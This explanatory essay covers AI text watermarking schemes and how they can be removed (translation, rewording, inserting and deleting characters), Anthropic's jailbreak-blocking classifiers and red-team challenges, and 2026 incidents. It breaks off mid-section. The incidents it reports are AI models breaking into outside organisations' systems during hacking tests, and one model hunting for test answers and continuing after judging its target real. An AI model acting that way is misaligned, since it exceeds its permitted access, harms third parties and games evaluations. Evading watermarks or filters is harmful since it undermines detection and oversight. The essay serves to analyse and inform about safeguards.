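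Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the watermark as a visiting scientist at OpenAI. He described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and discussed it again in an interview with Filan (2023). Hendrik Kirchner, who was later first author on the prover-verifier paper, had already built a working prototype, and Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include it in future GPT models. The scheme is usually called Gumbel-max. Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* describes it as unpublished but implemented at OpenAI.

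### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw with one that OpenAI can reconstruct later:

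1. The server feeds the secret key, the last few tokens and each candidate token i into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
2. The server computes r_i^(1/p_i) for each candidate, where p_i is the candidate's probability.
3. The model writes the token with the largest result.

Suppose the text so far is "The morning was" and the model is considering three tokens.

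| Next token | Probability p | Pseudorandom r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6^2 = 0.36 |
| quiet | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9^3.33 = 0.70 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3^5 = 0.002 |

The model writes "quiet", although "cold" was more probable. Improbable tokens get a higher exponent, which puts them at a disadvantage because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. "Cold" would have needed an r above 0.84 to beat "quiet", and "wet" would have needed an r above 0.93.

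Over many different contexts, the method picks each token with a frequency exactly equal to its probability p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p behaves like the wait for an alarm clock that rings at random at an average rate of p. When several such clocks run at once, the chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token's chance is p. The method therefore picks "cold" half the time, "quiet" 30% of the time and "wet" 20%.

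Under this scheme, the model always chooses the same next token when the key and the preceding tokens are the same. As a side effect, users might notice that it tends to repeat itself when asked the same question twice.

### Scoring a text

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r) to get a score. Higher values of r add more to the score. The word "quiet", with an r of 0.9, adds 2.30, whereas an r of 0.3 would add 0.36.

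If a person wrote the text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average contribution is 1 per token. The watermark favours tokens with a high r, so the average for watermarked text is higher, about 1.78 for the three probabilities above. But if the model gives one token a probability of 1, the watermark picks that token whatever its r is, and the average falls back to 1. Formulas and factual statements therefore carry little evidence, since the model has few plausible tokens to choose from.

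Longer texts are easier to identify because the watermark's effect on the score grows faster than the random variation. The score of an unwatermarked text with n tokens averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. Suppose the watermark adds 0.2 per token, an invented figure that allows for the many predictable tokens in ordinary prose. It then adds 20 points to the score of a 100-token text, where the standard deviation is 10, and about 3% of unwatermarked texts would score that high by chance. It adds 80 points to the score of a 400-token text, where the standard deviation is 20, and fewer than one unwatermarked text in 10,000 would score that high. Aaronson said that in practice a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

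OpenAI could instead have stored everything ChatGPT wrote and searched the archive. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he worried that answering such searches could reveal how other people had used the model. A match would also be weak evidence that ChatGPT was the source of text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### The White House commitments and the Wall Street Journal

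In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. CJR, a magazine about journalism, quotes the popular summary, in which the companies promised "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to tell users when content was AI-generated. In the full text, this commitment covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI did not break it by leaving ChatGPT's text unmarked, although someone who had read only the summary might think it had.

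On 4 August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a finished tool for detecting ChatGPT's text. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the Journal drew on internal documents and people inside the company. OpenAI had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. It was supposedly 99.9% effective given enough text, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI had decided at a meeting in early June to look at less controversial alternatives.

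Two surveys from April 2023 help explain the hesitation. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of both. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

Press coverage soon left out the second half of that condition. CJR wrote that nearly a third of loyal users would be "turned off" by the technology. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* said that close to a third of users would not like it. But the users had answered a question about competition, so their answers don't show what they would do if every chatbot had a watermark.

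OpenAI responded the same day by updating its May 2024 blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The company confirmed that it had developed a text watermark and said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. It called the method "highly accurate" but gave no figures, and it did not mention the surveys.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI's main technical objection was that people could remove the watermark easily. It wrote that the method withstood "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but that people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because each r depends on the preceding tokens. ChatGPT's server computes the r values with the special characters in place, while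 the detector computes them from the text without those characters and gets entirely different numbers.

Small edits damage the watermark less. If the pseudorandom function uses the four preceding tokens, replacing one token changes the number for that token and the next four. Replacing a random 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the original numbers unchanged (0.9^5), and replacing 25% leaves about 24%.

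Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, argue that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. They expect watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. That aim seems right to me for schools, where many students would paste an answer unchanged, but a watermark offers little protection against an organized propaganda campaign. Willison objects that a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark, so a company that acts alone loses customers and stops few cheats. This is a strong argument against one company going first, but it also supports a rule that binds all of them.

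OpenAI's other concern was that watermarking could "stigmatize use of AI" by non-native English speakers who use it for help with their writing. Gizmodo likened this to the bias of other AI detectors, but those rely on style and can flag a person's own plain English as machine-written. A watermark detector compares the text with numbers derived from a key, so people who write without ChatGPT should face the same small risk of a false alarm however good their English is.

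The harm OpenAI described would come mostly from correct detections. A student might write an essay, ask ChatGPT to correct the grammar, and then be accused of cheating because the corrected version carries the watermark. Schools could avoid this by allowing such help, but the detector cannot show how much help the student had. This concern is a good reason to limit who can use the detector and how they can use the results. It is a weaker reason for leaving the text unmarked, because a watermark causes no stigma if nobody can check for it.

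### What "99.9%" leaves out

A detector can miss watermarked text or flag text that a person wrote. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. The reported 99.9% could be the share of watermarked texts that OpenAI's detector caught, in which case the false-positive rate can't be worked out from it.

Suppose teachers check a million essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100,000 and students wrote 900,000. The detector catches 99.9% of ChatGPT's essays, or 99,900.

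| False-positive rate | Students wrongly flagged | ChatGPT essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 99,900 | 0.009% |

All three rows fit the claim that the tool is 99.9% effective. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common cheating is. If ChatGPT wrote only 10,000 of the million essays, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 9,900 false accusations and 9,990 correct ones, so about half of the accusations would be false.

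The figure might instead mean that 99.9% of all verdicts were right. That would leave 1,000 mistakes in a million verdicts, which could all be false accusations or all be missed essays. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in its update, writing that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives across large volumes of text, but it did not publish the rate.

Text length matters just as much, because a developer who reduces false positives by requiring a higher score will also miss more short texts. "Given enough text" could mean 300 tokens or 3,000, and a detector that needs 3,000 would be useless for most homework.

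The French company Mistral made a more informative claim on 2 December 2026. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported that Mistral's own version of Aaronson's method detected 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token responses, at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are less impressive than 99.9%, but a teacher could use them to work out what to expect.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind was more open about its watermark. In October 2024 it published a paper on SynthID-Text in Nature and released the code for other developers to use. Google had announced in May that it was using the watermark in the Gemini app, its rival to ChatGPT.

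SynthID-Text chooses words by a knockout tournament. The server draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, sometimes drawing the same token more than once. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a pseudorandom score, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. Suppose the scores are 0 or 1 and the server draws "cold", "quiet", "cold" and "wet". In the first round, "quiet" and "wet" score 1 and "cold" scores 0, so "quiet" and "wet" each beat a "cold". In the second round, "quiet" scores 1 and "wet" scores 0, so the model writes "quiet".

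The detector recomputes these scores for the tokens in a text. The scores average about one half for tokens that a person chose and higher for tokens that won a tournament. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on how to audit such systems, reports that SynthID-Text generally uses several tournament rounds and a window of four preceding tokens.

In the live test, Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. It found no statistically significant difference across about 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), people who compared answers side by side in a controlled study saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that the watermark does not annoy users. The ratings don't measure how often the detector recognizes Gemini's text, though the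 "20 million" is easy to misread as a test of detection. Google's researchers found that longer and less predictable texts carried more evidence of the watermark and that editing or paraphrasing weakened it.

The referees at Nature could examine the design and the experiments, and anyone can now test the published code on an open model. The watermark in Gemini is harder to check. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) distinguishes evidence about a family of watermarks from evidence about a deployment, and points out that companies have not published the settings they use in their products. Google has announced that it uses the watermark in the Gemini app, but an outsider can confirm this only with the secret key or a detector that Google runs.

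Some researchers have tried to find watermarks without a key by sending a model many carefully designed prompts and looking for unnatural patterns in its choices. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) applied such tests to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro but did not establish that any of them had a watermark.

A later audit, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), shows why such a result proves little. It ran a published test on Claude, which Anthropic says carries a version of SynthID-Text. The test found no watermark in any of ten initial configurations, although it detected one in a local model from similar amounts of data. A redesigned test found a large shift in the word choices of one model, Claude Fable, that was absent from two related models. But Claude refused some prompts, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, and something other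 than a watermark may have caused the shift. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the result as inconclusive.

### The EU's marking duty

The European Union's AI Act set a common rule, which voluntary commitments had not done. Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission published guidelines on 20 July 2026 and that the duty took effect on 2 August. The Act gives companies extra time for models they launched before that date, but not for newer ones.

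The duty changed companies' practices within months. Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would carry a watermark worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. InfoQ (2026) reported the same month that Google had built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini. OpenAI's help pages still described marking text as a goal.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). A student at Aaronson's lecture in 2022 had jokingly asked him to delay the watermark until May 2026, after graduation.

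*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks", and that business customers anywhere could switch it on for selected models. OpenAI did not name those models or explain which ChatGPT text was eligible. The announcement stated a firm intent to watermark ChatGPT text and named the method, but gave no exact date. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the EU rollout is complete. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default.

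textGrain deals with the repetition that Aaronson's scheme causes. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea in an interview with China Science Daily, 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but even with a fixed key the model can write either word. OpenAI sets a budget for how much of the model's randomness the key may use up.

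Leaving more to chance weakens the signal. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) considered a very long text of n tokens in which a fraction n^−p still carries the watermark after editing. The model's uncertainty about each token, defined as 1 minus the probability of the likeliest token, is about n^−q. They proved that the basic form of textGrain is detectable only when p + q is below 1/2, whereas earlier research had shown that Aaronson's watermark is detectable when 2p + q is below 1. For example, with 10,000 tokens and a q of 0.25, the likeliest token has a probability of about 90%. Ignoring constants, Aaronson's watermark would then remain detectable with about 3% of the tokens still marked, while textGrain would need about 10%.

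OpenAI and Mistral each compared their own method with rival ones. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison. Mistral reported that its method detected more text than textGrain or SynthID-Text when all three reduced the variety of answers by a similar amount.

OpenAI published figures for textGrain's performance. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

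These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 claim that its watermark was effective against paraphrasing. The earlier watermark may have been more robust, since the two methods differ and textGrain gives up some signal for variety. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the company never published the tests behind its claim. In the example of a million essays, textGrain's 1% target would also mean wrongly flagging 9,000 students.

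OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organizations use the text detector, but anyone can use its tool for checking images and, since July 2026, audio. Li defended the restriction by saying that an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flagged it. He also said that a positive result should only start a human review, because the detector cannot distinguish text that ChatGPT wrote from text it polished.

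The restriction protects the watermark and the people whom a false result might harm, but it makes the claims harder to check. In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that judged marking techniques partly by how easily others can verify them and whether one detector could work across companies. A closed detector with a private key does poorly by both criteria. Approved researchers could still test textGrain on fresh ChatGPT text from the EU and publish how often the detector finds the mark, along with its false-positive rate. *Watermarking* proposes an audit for the EU duty with separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a company's model and for wrongly ruling the model out.

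## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers in public products and internal tests

Anthropic has said publicly that it uses its constitutional classifiers, which are filters around a language model that block help with weapons capable of mass killing. OpenAI does not seem to have made a similar statement about prover-verifier games. Anthropic described the classifiers in a preprint in January 2025, invited the public to attack them in February, and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May.

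That statement applied to the model customers use. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and that it had run those tests without the filters and monitoring it uses on public models.

### How the filters work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that people without scientific training would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions before they could make a weapon, so a single answer would help them little.

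The filters are themselves language models. Anthropic trains them in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filters should allow and what they should block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones.
2. A model without safety training writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers.
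3. Other programs multiply these synthetic examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trains the filters on the results, along with a stock of ordinary requests that they should let through.

One filter checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer mid-sentence. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a category to the constitution and retrain the filters without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

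### What the preprint measured

The preprint's main results come from two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, and report this in the abstract as "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got all ten answers in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

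The second system needed less computing power, covered only chemical weapons, and was tested with automated attacks instead of human attackers. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant.

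No system in the preprint therefore had both thousands of hours of human testing and a low refusal rate. The chemical version's narrow subject also helped keep its refusal rate low. When the team used its improved methods to cover the prototype's full range of weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the chemical version, though the team may have counted refusals slightly differently in the two cases.

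The Decoder reported the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and the 23.7% increase in compute, and repeated the researchers' warning that new attacks might get through. Willison objected to the goal of the human test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports obtained substantial answers, judged by the half-detail standard, to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that many such answers scored well with the automatic grader but were of little use to an attacker.

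Anthropic's reasoning holds for a weapon that takes months of guidance to build, but Willison is right about threats that need only a few good answers. Anthropic later conceded that its protection against such threats was weaker.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get past the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the preprint. The filters held for five days, after which four entrants got past them on all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and published the result three days after the challenge ended.

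According to the post, 339 people attempted jailbreaks. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), however, 339 is the number who got past the filters on the first question. That count excludes anyone who failed at that stage, so the success rate among everyone who tried was probably lower than 4 in 339.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They got immediate automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally fix a weakness once it noticed one. But a determined criminal would have more than a week. The four winners each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average, which is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a modest one for an organised group.

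### From preprint to product

According to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The protections belong to AI Safety Level 3, a tier in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), "Real-time classifier guards based on Constitutional Classifiers are deployed for Claude Opus 4."

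Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections, was adding them as a precaution, and might remove them if they proved unnecessary. The filters at first covered only biological weapons. Crouse wrote that the new standards were meant to reduce misuse for chemical or nuclear weapons, which fits the standards as a whole but not the filters at the time. Anthropic said the filters would work consistently everywhere it offered the model, including on platforms run by other companies. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

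The filters in Opus 4 differed from those the public attacked in February. In the safeguards report, Anthropic said the production filters were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, and warned that they might be less robust. The challenge therefore supports the general approach, but its figures do not describe Opus 4. Anthropic tested candidate versions before release, internally and with outside partners, and opened an ongoing programme that pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the deployed filters.

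That programme comes closest to outside confirmation, because its participants attack the filters in the product. But Anthropic chooses the participants and decides what to publish about their findings. Users have also found some evidence by accident. In a comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Kaj Sotala reported that Claude Opus had stopped mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, just after mentioning "biological monitoring". Sotala guessed that a bioengineering filter had interrupted it. If so, a filter was running and had made a mistake, though a user cannot tell how Anthropic trained it.

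### The 2026 version

In further tests, Anthropic's researchers found two classes of attack that could get past the earlier filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these attacks also made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attack scores suggested to the researchers that someone could find an attack that reduced the model's capability less.

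In the new design, the filters evaluate each answer together with the prompt that produced it. The first check, called a probe, needs very little computing power because it uses numbers the model has already calculated while writing. It sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger filter.

Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in what it calls a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system judges live conversations without affecting them. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 preprint, but they also list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation of filters, so most of the improvement came before the new system. The "40x" reduction in computation in the abstract is relative to an intermediate design that used about 50% more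 computation than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over roughly 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Earlier testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older filters. At that rate, testers would expect to find three or four in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none in a system no better than the old one. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish how much stronger the new filters are.

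It is also less clear than in May 2025 what runs in the product. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". This appears to say that the product uses it, but the sentence may describe only the shadow trial, since their deployment figures come from there.

Several outside organisations have attacked the filters to test them. Anthropic credits Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute with testing prototypes by early 2025. The 2026 paper thanks the British institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute), its American counterpart CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI for testing "various versions", but does not report which version each tested or what they found.

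### What other companies disclosed, and how their models held up

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined Anthropic in saying that their strongest models might help someone make a biological weapon and that safeguards kept the risk down. That August, Stein-Perlman, whose blog tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared what each had disclosed. Anthropic had published the most, followed by OpenAI. Both had outlined their filters and given decent evidence that the filters were robust, though in Stein-Perlman's view neither had made a complete safety case. OpenAI's system also has two tiers. A fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and one that uses more compute examines those that do.

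Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost no information on the subject, not even a statement that filters blocked harmful answers. xAI said it had "deployed filters" against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, but did not explain what they were. It also said its models answered almost no harmful requests even with the filters off. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Grok 4 did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, but he said xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose.

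A company that discloses little may still have good filters, so the filters have to be tested. FAR.AI tested those of four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026). It ran the same automated attacks on each model, using several hundred thousand prompts in all, and estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks.

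| Company | Disclosure about filters in 2025 | FAR.AI's result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outline of the filters and evidence from red-teaming | Claude Fable 5: none found, estimated cost above $14,000 |
| OpenAI | Similar, in less depth | GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost nothing | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 |
| xAI | That it had filters, but not what they were | Grok 4.5: $58 for every field tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

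The two companies that disclosed most in 2025 had the most robust models a year later. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but companies with good results have more reason to publish them.

FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a lower bound on the number of jailbreaks that can be found in each model. It assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that an expert could discover many more jailbreaks in some models, sometimes ten times as many. FAR.AI had also already tested filters for Anthropic, one of the companies it ranked.

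Fable 5's result came after Anthropic had fixed a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to the model in June because of the jailbreak and lifted the restriction on 30 June, after the fix. The leaderboard is good evidence that Fable 5's public safeguards now resist common attacks, but it doesn't show which safeguard is responsible, because outsiders see only that the product refused.

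FAR.AI published nothing about copies of the models that run without those safeguards. Anthropic supplies one such copy, Claude Mythos, to trusted organisations. Developers also run these copies themselves when they test what a model can do.

### The July 2026 disclosures

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. It had been testing its models' hacking ability internally, and they had entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the safeguards it uses on released models "were intentionally not enabled", because the test was meant to measure what the models could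 do.

Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and that in six of them Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

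The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. All three ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, but they still had their safety training. That training did not reliably stop them. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but then decided it was in a simulation after all. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic noted that its newest model had behaved best, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

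None of this contradicts Anthropic's May 2025 statement, which was about filters against biological weapons on a different model, as sold to customers. Anthropic also did not say that the classifiers missing from the 2026 tests were constitutional classifiers. But it would be a mistake to read the statement as meaning that every running copy of Claude had filters.

Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". The company did not include a test to support this claim, though it may well be true. An outside evaluator could check this by running the recorded sessions through the public filters. Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

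### Corrections and omissions

On 3 August, Anthropic corrected the name of the test in OpenAI's incident but left a more important inconsistency in its post. Near the beginning, Anthropic wrote that the two organisations it had reached had not detected the intrusion and that it was still trying to reach the third. At the end, it wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", as if it had heard from all three.

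OpenAI's account changed much more. OpenAI made some of the changes within days by updating the original post, and others in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a technical report on 26 August.

| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | Mainly an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release |
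| Others affected | Only Hugging Face named | Also accounts on four other services, and a customer of the cloud company Modal |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May |

Companies often revise their first report of a security incident, and OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary. The last change matters most because it moved the first warning from July to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted another warning in the technical report, in which a security tool alerted staff on 27 June and the people on call decided the test did not need to stop.

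Journalists and competitors had pressed for a fuller account. Fortune reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things even after the August report. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report.

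OpenAI did more than Anthropic to test what its public safeguards would have done. It found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A model can evidently behave very differently in internal tests than in a public product, so a safety result from one setting may be weak evidence about the other.

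The company also claimed that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But this claim refers to OpenAI's monitoring system in late August, after investigators had used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitors used in early July might have missed it.

### Why the monitors were off

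Both companies had a sound reason to switch off the filters. To learn how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to test it without a filter that refuses dangerous requests. With the filter on, the developer might underestimate what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could do with the model.

This reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the model's score unless somebody steps in. OpenAI says that before July such monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run on the tests that led to the intrusion. The August post does not explain why. Computing overhead may have played a part, since the expanded monitoring adds some.

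Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made a broader criticism of AI companies at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, that "internal safeguards have not been deployed", and that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some recent incidents. He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model.

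Gioino noted that Chan did not point to a specific case. The companies' disclosures describe two such cases, and OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT's instructions and software supports the point about unrepresentative tests. The disclosures do not show that internal models generally run without safeguards, and OpenAI's description of its earlier monitoring suggests that it had some monitoring, with gaps.

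Gioino also wrote that OpenAI's report showed its monitoring "failed to flag" what the agents were doing. This merges two failures. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and staff let the test continue after the security tool that Axios described raised an alarm. Better detection would not have fixed either problem. OpenAI needed rules about where monitors must run and who has to stop a test.

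OpenAI announced both in August. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where the model can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This statement that an internal safeguard is in use is specific enough for someone with access to OpenAI's records to check. Anthropic was vaguer in its July post. It promised to expand the monitoring of its test transcripts, but did not say when or which tests the monitoring would cover.

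## GPT-5.3-Codex and the law on false safety statements

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog over AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The group said OpenAI lacked safeguards it had promised for models it used internally. The complaint came five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A California law known as SB 53, in force since January, lets the state seek penalties when a company breaks its own safety framework.

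OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In a launch post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company promised its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date", including safety training, automated monitoring and limits on access. Those measures guard against misuse by customers, but the Midas Project was worried about misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes.

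### The disputed clause

The rule comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each capability level, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, OpenAI committed to "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column contains no other condition.

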